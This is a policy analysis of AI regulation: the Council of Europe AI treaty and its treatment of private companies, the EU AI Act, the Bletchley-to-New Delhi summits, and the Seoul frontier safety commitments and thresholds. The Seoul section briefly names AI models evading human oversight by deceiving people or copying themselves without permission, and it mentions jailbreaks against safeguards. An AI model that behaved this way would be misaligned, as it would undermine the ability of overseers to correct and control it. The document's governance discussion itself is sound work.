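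A badly designed version might be illegal, because the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban could cover a model that predicted criminal fraud from claimants' nationality and address alone, but probably not one that compares declared income with other records.

If the city switched the model on in December 2026, neither Article 16 nor the Act's high-risk duties would bind it, because the treaty is not in force and the Act's duties would not apply for another year. The city would still have to obey the Act's prohibitions, data protection law and discrimination law.

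### Whether the missing categories weaken the treaty

The treaty's lack of a high-risk class does not necessarily mean that it protects people less, because such a class also excludes some systems. To stay out of the Act's high-risk class, a supplier can argue that an official's decision caused the harm and the software only informed it. It can also argue that an intrusion on privacy was proportionate and therefore violated no one's rights. If the supplier succeeds, most of the Act's duties no longer apply. The treaty's general duties have no such test and cover any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

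The argument is right about coverage but less convincing about what the duties require. Under the Act's rule on profiling, many systems that judge individuals, including the city's fraud model, already cannot use the exemption. The treaty also has thresholds, because its duties on information and procedural guarantees depend on whether each state considers an effect significant. The Act also specifies what a supplier must do, while Article 16 of the treaty mainly requires a government to have a procedure.

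Once the Act's specific duties apply, they would probably help a claimant in the city more than the treaty would. The treaty would do more for someone harmed by a system outside the Act's list, if the government had written strict measures.

### General-purpose models

The treaty covers AI broadly but sets no special duties for the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI, among them Britain, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. It covers provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and the reporting of serious incidents. The study uses the legal texts as of 30 July 2026 and records confirmed gaps as well as rules. AI helped extract the provisions, and outside experts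 checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The study included only texts that defined general-purpose AI or a similar class, or that responded to risks specific to it. Any text that dealt with loss of human control over AI, or with AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, qualified automatically. The treaty did not qualify, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that it placed no obligation aimed at general-purpose AI on the eight jurisdictions they count as having negotiated or signed it.

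This finding means only that the treaty contains no duty that arises because a model is unusually general or capable. Article 16 can still apply to a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, because the chatbot is an AI system under Article 2 and the drafters' examples of covered activities include building and fine-tuning models. The study also acknowledges that its criteria come partly from the AI Act, so they favour texts written in the EU's style.

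The gap still matters because states may rely on their existing measures, and few have binding measures for these models. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide requirements for providers to assess systemic risk, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Japan, which has signed the treaty, had no binding provisions in any of the four areas.

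### Whether a human rights treaty can address catastrophic risk

Human rights law covers catastrophic risks, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help, because states have a duty to protect life. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. It found that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew of the danger and did too little. By analogy, a government that had credible warnings that a model could help people make a biological weapon would have to take reasonable precautions. Article 16 of the AI convention also supports this, because it takes severity into account and a catastrophe would be extremely severe.

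The larger difficulty is that Article 16 starts from a system's context and intended use. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, so examining any single application does not reveal them. A city that uses a model to answer questions about housing has no reason to test whether it can help design a virus, so even a thorough assessment could miss the danger. The clause on bans has a similar limit because it concerns uses of AI, while the danger may lie in what a model can do.

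The probability of an unprecedented disaster is also much harder to estimate than the city's rate of false alarms, which can be counted. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths. If the chance is one in 100, the expected toll is 10,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much. Article 16 does not set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Some companies set capability thresholds for their own models, but the treaty has no equivalent.

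The treaty's remedies are also poorly suited to such cases. Someone refused a benefit can contest the decision and receive the missed payments, but a complaint can't undo the deaths in a mass-casualty attack. Prevention would have to begin with developers, but most frontier models come from the United States and China, and neither country is a party to the treaty. Even in countries that join, the exclusions for defence, national security and research leave out some of the most relevant work.

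A government could still use Article 16 to require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. The parties could also recommend this interpretation at their Conference. The EU already has binding duties for models with systemic risk. Its 2025 code of practice describes these duties in more detail and lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks to assess, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

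## How the Council of Europe convention came to treat private companies

The first drafts of the Framework Convention covered both companies and public authorities. Under the final text, each state decides whether to apply the treaty's detailed provisions to companies that act on their own behalf. The published drafts show roughly when this changed, but the reasons are harder to establish because governments negotiated in private and kept their positions confidential.

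### From common rules to a national choice

The committee that wrote the Council's 2020 feasibility study wanted the treaty to cover companies. So did the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. The Assembly argued in 2020 that companies' own ethical principles were no substitute for regulation, because such principles do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. Ævarsdóttir (2024) describes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* how governments moved away from that position. She is an Icelandic parliamentarian who attended several plenary meetings of the negotiating committee for the Assembly.

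The negotiating committee published its first draft on 30 June 2022. The draft covered the design, development and use of AI by both public and private bodies. It distinguished AI "providers", who develop systems, from AI "users", who use them. It also defined "AI subjects", the people a system affects, and gave them rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know when they were dealing with a machine. A revised draft in February 2023 kept nearly all of this.

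Governments had hardly begun to negotiate by then. The European Commission could not negotiate for the EU until the member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, and its officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had one, according to Hoxtell. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The early drafts are therefore better evidence of the committee's starting point than of any agreement among governments to cover companies.

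Earlier drafts could specify the duties of AI developers and users toward the people affected. The July 2023 draft removed providers, users and subjects from the text, along with individual rights and the wording that named private actors. From then on, the treaty placed duties only on states.

This still left open whether states would have to extend those duties to companies. The December 2023 draft contained three options. Option A kept private actors within the treaty's scope. Options B and C treated them differently from public authorities, and would have required states to take appropriate steps in the private sector or to address its risks progressively. Ævarsdóttir supported Option A, but some governments were not ready to cover companies and public authorities equally.

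When the committee met in January 2024, the talks stalled over a choice between two other models. The United States led a group that wanted the treaty to cover companies only if a state opted them in, a position that Canada, Japan and Britain supported. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, while allowing states to opt them out.

Both models would have let a state choose not to cover companies, so the main legal difference was whether companies were covered by default. This mattered a good deal politically, because under the EU's model a government that did not want to cover companies would have had to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell points out that the final compromise spared the United States this embarrassment.

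American negotiators had said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector and for companies working on its behalf. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators did not want to commit the country to regulating companies under rules Congress had not passed. Contractors were easier to include because Congress had already given the executive branch the power to set terms for them.

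Commission officials argued that AI could threaten people's rights whether a public authority or a company used it, so a treaty covering only the public sector would be too limited. Their approach also matched the AI Act, which covers both. But the EU had less need for the treaty to cover companies than its arguments suggest, since the Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. The Commission and several member states, including Germany, France and Spain, also cared more about attracting many signatories than about strict wording, so they had a strong reason to compromise if the United States refused to sign.

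Before the last plenary, the committee circulated new options with opt-out clauses. One allowed a state to exclude companies only under strict conditions and still required it to take appropriate steps against the risks they posed. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted that version, because she expected only a minority of states to opt out. Instead, a drafting group of governments produced a different compromise and presented it to the plenary too late for meaningful debate.

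The committee finished its work on 14 March 2024. In April the Assembly proposed amendments on subjects such as national security and whistleblowers, but none to the clause on companies. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen that question. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

### What Article 3(1)(b) requires

The final text divides private actors by whom they are working for. Article 3(1)(a) covers those acting on behalf of public authorities, and a state must apply the whole treaty to them. Article 3(1)(b) covers private actors' other activities involving AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

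Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from these private activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. Each state must declare how it will do so when it signs or ratifies. It can apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain the duties that public authorities face, including protecting human rights, documenting systems and assessing risks.

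According to the explanatory report, a state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it does not necessarily need new legislation, and voluntary measures count. A government could therefore rely partly on a code of conduct that companies are not required to follow.

The final clause is a hybrid of the American and European proposals:

| Model | Position if a state declares nothing | What a state can declare |
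|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (US proposal) | The treaty does not cover companies acting on their own behalf | That it will cover them |
| Opt-out (EU proposal) | The treaty covers them | That it will exempt them |
| Final text | The state must address the risks they pose, and must still make a declaration | That it will apply the treaty's own provisions or take other measures |

Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in approach prevailed is right about the treaty's detailed provisions, which extend to independent companies only if a state chooses to apply them. But the treaty is not purely opt-in, because a state that does not make that choice still has obligations concerning those companies. The Commission also secured the requirement that each state explain its choice.

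A state also may not use the clause to cut back its existing international duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It cannot escape the clause by making a reservation, because the treaty permits only one kind, for federal states. Its reports to the Conference of the Parties must cover what it has done about private actors. Ævarsdóttir says negotiators added this reporting duty as part of the compromise, and sees it as making up for the looser rules on companies.

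A party may amend its declaration at any time. The drafters expect states that begin with other measures to do more as their regulation of the private sector develops. But the clause does not prevent a government that has promised to apply the treaty in full from later switching to other measures.

### What the EU and Ukraine declared

The EU and Ukraine made opposite choices about private actors in their declarations, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces. The EU will use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It adds that other EU law may also contribute. Data protection law is a likely example.

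This is the more demanding choice, but its practical effect depends on the Act. About ten weeks after the EU ratified the treaty, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed the Act's high-risk duties. This also delayed much of what the EU had offered under its declaration. The declaration does not mention development separately, so a company still building a system is covered mainly to the extent that the Act or another EU law already regulates it.

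In May 2025 Ukraine declared, in wording close to the treaty's own, that it would take other appropriate measures to fulfil its duty, consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. The declaration names no law, regulator or deadline, so nobody could use it to check whether Ukraine had kept its promise. Ukraine would have to supply that detail in its reports to the Conference.

Many governments have put off the choice. Eight states have signed since late February 2025, and only Ukraine made a declaration when it signed. The other seven, including Switzerland, Uruguay and Albania, can still wait until they ratify to make one.

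### One hiring tool in three countries

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applications and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring ones. Supermarket chains in Poland, Ukraine and Switzerland use it. The software was trained on past hiring decisions, and it shortlists 30% of male applicants but only 18% of equally qualified women.

A woman whom the software rejects may have a claim under discrimination law in any of these countries, but she would have difficulty getting evidence, because she sees only her own rejection and may not know that software made the decision. The treaty's provisions on documentation, information and complaints could help her, but only if they apply to a private employer. The comparison below assumes that the treaty is in force and binds all three countries, Poland through the EU.

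The EU's declaration invokes the AI Act, which applies in Poland and lists recruitment software as high-risk. From December 2027, the supplier will have to check its training data for bias and design the software so that people can oversee it. The supermarket will have to tell applicants that it uses the system. The rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision and complain to a regulator. She would have these rights under the Act even if the EU had never joined the treaty.

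In Ukraine, the treaty's detailed provisions would not apply to the supermarket. The government would still have to address the risk of biased hiring, but it could choose how. It might enforce its discrimination law more actively, publish guidance for employers, or encourage suppliers to use HUDERIA, the Council's voluntary assessment method. None of these would necessarily entitle the applicant to learn why the software rejected her. If Ukraine joins the EU, it will have to apply the AI Act, which would probably help her more than Ukraine's current promise under the treaty.

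Switzerland has signed without a declaration, so its duty to the applicant is undecided. If it ratified and chose to apply the treaty's own provisions, it would need measures that gave her enough information to contest the decision, subject to the treaty's qualifications about significant effects. If it chose other measures, she would be in much the same position as the applicant in Ukraine. A government that ratified without a declaration would breach its duty to make one, but would still have to address the risks.

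The supplier might find it cheaper to sell the European version of its software everywhere. Applicants in Ukraine and Switzerland would then benefit from better training data. But the AI Act's rule that employers in Poland must tell applicants about the software would not bind employers in those two countries.

If a Ukrainian ministry used the same software to hire clerks, Article 3(1)(a) would apply because the ministry is a public authority, and Ukraine's declaration would make no difference. An applicant to the ministry could have a stronger claim to information than an applicant to the supermarket, even if the software rejected both for the same reason.

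### Loophole, exemption or indirect regulation

In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously approved an opinion that called the separate approach to the private sector "a significant loophole". The assembly argued that private companies develop and use many AI systems, so a treaty mainly about governments would miss much of the risk. It also objected that people could not predict what the treaty would require of companies in each country. It urged all Council of Europe member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it.

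The Assembly argues that states already have legal duties to protect people from abuses by private actors. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly recognised such duties. In the Assembly's view, letting states choose a looser approach for companies contradicts that principle.

Other bodies made similar criticisms. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which observed the negotiations, saw an "important protection gap". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned before the final plenary that limiting the treaty to public authorities and their contractors would contradict its overall purpose. Campaign groups wrote to the negotiators that leaving out the private sector would give companies a "blank check".

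In a letter to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, campaigners argued that if American law conflicted with some provisions, the United States could seek an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards. The compromise partly answers this objection, because any state may still apply the treaty fully to companies. But it removed the common minimum that campaigners wanted. The United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty, so the concession may have secured only its signature.

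The treaty exempts national security activities under Article 3(2), but Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to address the risks that companies create. Hoxtell therefore overstates the exemption in describing most private-sector activity as exempt, a stronger claim than the Assembly's. Hoxtell does acknowledge that states must explain how they will deal with the risks from companies.

A more accurate reading is that the treaty regulates independent companies indirectly, by requiring the state to address private conduct. The European Convention on Human Rights works similarly. An employee cannot take a private employer to the Strasbourg court, but can complain that the state failed to protect them from that employer. On this reading, a government that ignored private AI would breach the Framework Convention even if it had chosen the option of taking other appropriate measures.

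The two choices may also be closer than they seem, because even a state that applies the treaty's own provisions (Chapters II to VI) to companies can often comply through existing laws, guidance or industry agreements. But that state has a more specific duty, since it must have measures on each subject the chapters cover, including complaints and documentation. A state that chooses other measures could address bias in recruitment without giving applicants a new way to complain.

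Reading the clause as indirect regulation therefore establishes that states have a duty, but does little to show that the duty is demanding. A state that did nothing would clearly breach it. It would be much harder to show that a voluntary code for employers was inappropriate, especially before a Conference that cannot issue binding rulings. The clause can fairly be called a loophole, but calling it an exemption understates what states have agreed to do. Ævarsdóttir hoped that reports and peer pressure would make the duty stricter over time, which will depend on how closely governments question each other's choices.

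### The closed drafting group

Only potential parties, meaning states and the EU, could join the drafting group where governments worked out the compromise. This excluded campaign groups and companies, as well as Ævarsdóttir, even though she represented one of the Council's own institutions. She could submit written proposals and speak in the plenaries, but the drafting group met before each plenary.

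Governments told Hoxtell that they wanted to work quickly and speak candidly, and that leaks had already complicated the talks. The United States and Britain pressed for confidentiality. The Commission at first preferred to include civil society in the drafting, but gave way after some EU member states sided with the Americans and the British.

The wider negotiations included 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Organisations without observer status could join only if all member states agreed, which probably kept some out. Those admitted could comment on the drafts that the committee circulated but had little time to do so. They could not see the drafting group's confidential papers, so they struggled to consult their own members. Campaigners often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary so that officials would acknowledge them.

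Confidentiality was not unusual for the Council. In the 1960s it rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties and decided to publish explanatory reports, which help readers interpret a treaty without revealing what each government argued. Ævarsdóttir objects instead to the lack of consultation at the end, which she contrasts with the Council's earlier practice. Hoxtell argues that excluding civil society from the drafting also went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for civil society's meaningful participation.

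Civil society still had some influence. Hoxtell credits campaigners with helping to secure the requirement for risk and impact assessments in Article 16, and the stated expectation that national security work will respect international law. A government negotiator also said the campaigners' arguments affected both the treaty and the explanatory report. Campaigners had much less success on how the treaty would treat private companies, the issue the drafting group settled last.

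### What companies did

Large technology companies had a formal partnership with the Council of Europe before work on the treaty began. In November 2017, eight companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and six associations exchanged letters with the Council's secretary general. By June 2021 the partnership had 25 members, 13 of them American, according to the Council of Europe (2021).

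The letters committed the partners to little more than sharing information and cooperating where appropriate. The partners could use the Council's logo to publicise the relationship, and neither side had to support anything the other did. The main benefit for companies was access to policymaking. The Council intended their representatives to sit "side-by-side with governments and civil society" when it made policy on digital technology, and promised to involve its partners fully in the committee preparing the AI treaty.

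Few of them took up the offer. The Council's records of the preparatory committee's first four plenaries, from November 2019 to February 2021, list only two partners as attending all four: Microsoft and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. Associations of telecoms operators and small technology firms attended some of the meetings. Apple, Facebook and Google are not listed at any of them.

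The attendance lists show that most of the partners did not regularly attend the preparatory committee. Attendance is a poor measure of influence, however, because a company can also speak to officials privately or work through an association. DigitalEurope, for instance, was itself a partner and represented 61 large technology companies.

Companies could also reply to a public consultation that the committee held between March and May 2021. It drew 260 submissions, 234 of them from Europe. Civil society sent 31% and public authorities 28%, according to *AI policy, message delivered*, an article by ECNL, a legal organisation that campaigned for a strong treaty. ECNL attributes the large civil-society response to campaigners' efforts to publicise the consultation. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI multi stakeholder consultation* page has all the replies in three alphabetical volumes, so the companies'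 contributions are much easier to trace than the governments' later positions.

Hoxtell reports that respondents to the consultation broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed about whether it should regulate the private sector directly. A minority, many of them from business and technical organisations, worried that rigid or uniform rules could hinder innovation or become outdated. Others wanted separate rules for different sectors, or thought voluntary self-regulation could supplement or replace binding measures.

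The private-sector participants in the formal negotiations included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation. The Chamber submitted written comments on the draft in 2023. Hoxtell cites these comments as evidence that business saw value in a binding treaty focused on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The companies mainly wanted a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, and duties consistent with the OECD's principles and the AI Act. They also wanted the treaty to recognise that a system's developer and the business using it have different responsibilities, and they resisted heavy compliance costs and disclosure duties. The final treaty uses the OECD's definition, but governments had their own reasons for choosing it.

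Company representatives said relatively little in the negotiations, and far fewer of them attended the plenaries after the July 2023 draft appeared. Hoxtell argues that they had little left to worry about, because the treaty would contain general principles for governments to interpret and place no new duties directly on companies. American companies did not expect it to lead to new regulation at home, and European companies would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. The closed drafting group may be another reason, since governments made the important decisions there and companies had less reason to attend the plenaries.

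The evidence does not establish that companies persuaded the United States to propose the opt-in model. Hoxtell attributes the American position to the limits of existing US law and the politics of Congress, and does not report that companies asked for the model. Many governments also wanted the general principles and flexible duties that companies favoured, for their own reasons.

The evidence does not rule out corporate influence either. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, only one of them from the private sector, and interviewees may understate their own role. Companies could also have lobbied governments in Washington, London or Tokyo, and the Council's attendance lists would not show this. To test this, researchers would need records of any such lobbying meetings and the governments' negotiating instructions, neither of which the Council publishes.

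### Microsoft's agreement with the Council

Microsoft has since formed a closer relationship with the Council. Daws (2026) reported in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* that the two signed an agreement on AI and responsible technological development in Strasbourg in October 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) described it as a framework for cooperating to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its announcement pictured Alain Berset, the secretary general, with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

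The agreement came more than two years after negotiators finished the treaty's text, so it could not have affected the clause on private actors. It could have more effect on how governments put the treaty into practice, because much of the practical guidance is still being developed. Later in October, the Council's steering committee on digital technologies adopted two new parts of HUDERIA, one on consulting the people affected and one on roles and responsibilities in AI, according to the Council of Europe's AI news page.

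The treaty's drafters also expected business to have some part in its follow-up. The Conference of the Parties is supposed to help governments cooperate with "relevant stakeholders", a term the drafters understood to include industry representatives. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that work because it sells AI to governments, and the treaty's full duties will cover any system it runs on behalf of the parties' public authorities.

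## The AI summits and the safety commitments companies signed

In November 2023, while the Council of Europe's negotiators were still arguing over whether their treaty should cover companies, Britain invited governments and AI developers to a summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, but none of the four produced a treaty. Companies made the most specific promises, agreeing in Seoul to set limits on the risks they would accept from their own models.

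States adopted a non-binding text at each summit. The United States, Britain and China all joined the first and latest texts, but at least one of them was missing from each of the two in between.

| Summit | Main text | Joined by | US | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
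| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 57 countries on the first day, plus organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park: shared concern and a testing plan

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or developers failed to control them. The governments were most worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The summit's main achievement was getting both the United States and China to accept this.

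The countries' commitments were modest compared with their language about catastrophe. They resolved to build a shared understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, support safety research and meet again in 2024, none of which requires a government to restrict any model. The declaration says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

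A smaller group, which did not include China, met on the second day. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists ten countries, the EU, and developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The participants agreed to collaborate on testing new models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside experts test models before and after release, while developers remained responsible for running their own tests.

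The companies also agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain had just created an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open their models to the institute had not yet given it access before release. The testing plan had no deadline or penalty, so Britain could do little to compel them.

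Participants at Bletchley also discussed stricter ideas. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. One suggestion was that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, perhaps only for models whose capabilities passed a threshold. They left these ideas for later summits.

Inviting companies to help design the tests drew criticism from the start. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives at the talks. She welcomed testing before release but warned against entrenching "a handful of private actors", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

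### Seoul: a plan for thresholds and a network of institutes

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration that included support for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. On the second day, ministers from a larger group signed a more detailed statement. Both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

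The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it were able to give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

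Britain's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), presented this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, but the ministers themselves stated only a plan and an "ambition". China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also not on the list of signatories.

In a statement of intent attached to their declaration, the leaders' group also proposed an international network of the public institutes that several countries were setting up to test AI models. Members would share testing methods and data, track safety incidents and, where appropriate, exchange information about particular models.

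The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Several governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

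The new name describes the network's work fairly well. Its members can agree on how to test a model, which matters because two institutes using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. But the Seoul statement gave them no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

### Paris and New Delhi: safety becomes a minor theme

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the summit's priorities, which included wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. Its paragraph on safety praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains no risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them by the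 time of this summit.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, but the French list has Estonia twice. The list also includes universities, consumer groups and one AI company, Hugging Face.

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American government gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would join only initiatives "in the UK's national interest". These refusals are weak evidence that either government opposed safety rules in particular, because the statement had so few.

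In February 2026 the Indian government brought all three countries back with a declaration that committed them to even less. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not contain the word "safety". In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Elsewhere they mostly "take note" of voluntary platforms and guides for spreading AI to more countries. The declaration had 88 endorsements at the end of the summit and 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

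India also announced new company commitments. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes their two promises to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Better testing could prevent some harm, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Gujarati. But neither promise limits what a company may build or release.

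DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also found that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi, unlike at Bletchley. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech.

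### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the start of the Seoul summit, are more precise than any of the four texts that states adopted. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

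Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what companies must do and explain:

- They assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
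- They explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the learned values that anyone would need to copy it) from theft.
- They state in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, they will "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

The remaining commitments concern accountability. Companies assign staff and resources to meeting the commitments, keep improving their methods, and report publicly on this work. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

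The promise not to develop or deploy is the most important, because it could cost a company a lot of money. But it depends entirely on the threshold, which the company chooses. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set thresholds at which risks become severe. Companies have done some of their part, but governments have not agreed on any thresholds.

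Under the Seoul commitments, the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to proceed, though its home government may offer "input". The thresholds should be consistent with any relevant international agreements that the government has joined, but no agreement in force sets a level of AI capability at which a developer must stop. If a threshold were set in law, the company could not move it after an inconvenient test result, and a regulator could demand the evidence and punish a breach.

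There are good reasons to let companies set safety thresholds before governments do. Companies know their models better than officials do, and they can revise a threshold in weeks. But they can also relax a threshold when keeping to it becomes expensive.

### How one company applied a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release a model called Claude Opus 4. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3.

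According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. Before releasing the model, it made the weights harder to steal and the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

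Anthropic was unsure whether its model had reached the threshold, but it took the cautious view and added safeguards. It still released the model because it judged those safeguards sufficient, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree. A competitor with the same test results could have decided that its model was still below the threshold.

Developers sometimes run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. If 10 of 100 volunteers using only a search engine produce a workable plan for making a toxin, and 25 of another 100 succeed with the new model, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A company whose threshold is "significant help" must still decide whether that increase is significant, which leaves room for disagreement.

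The choice of comparison matters as much. If a rival's model already on sale lets 22 volunteers in 100 succeed, a new model that lets 25 succeed adds only 3 points. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to competitors this way, and they warn that standards could weaken across companies as a result. If every developer allowed itself up to 5 points more than the best model on the market, five releases could raise the success rate from 10% to 35% without any company crossing its own threshold.

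### Which companies have kept the promise

The simplest check is whether a company has published a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of those that have. Zhang and colleagues, who draw on METR's work, report that twelve companies had published one as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Eight of the twenty signatories had not.

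METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. It also does not count the other two, IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise compliance from 60% to 70%, but METR is right to leave out IBM's document, because it does not deal with severe risks as the commitments require. Samsung's is at least a safety framework, though for a narrower kind of product.

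All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) are among the eight. In December 2024, a state-backed industry alliance in China organised a separate set of safety commitments, which covered testing before release. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Follow-through in China also looks limited. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

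The Seoul deadline probably prompted some companies to act. More than half of the published or announced frameworks date from 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. But the first frameworks came before Seoul, including Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023. And by 2025 companies could see that the EU was about to require something similar.

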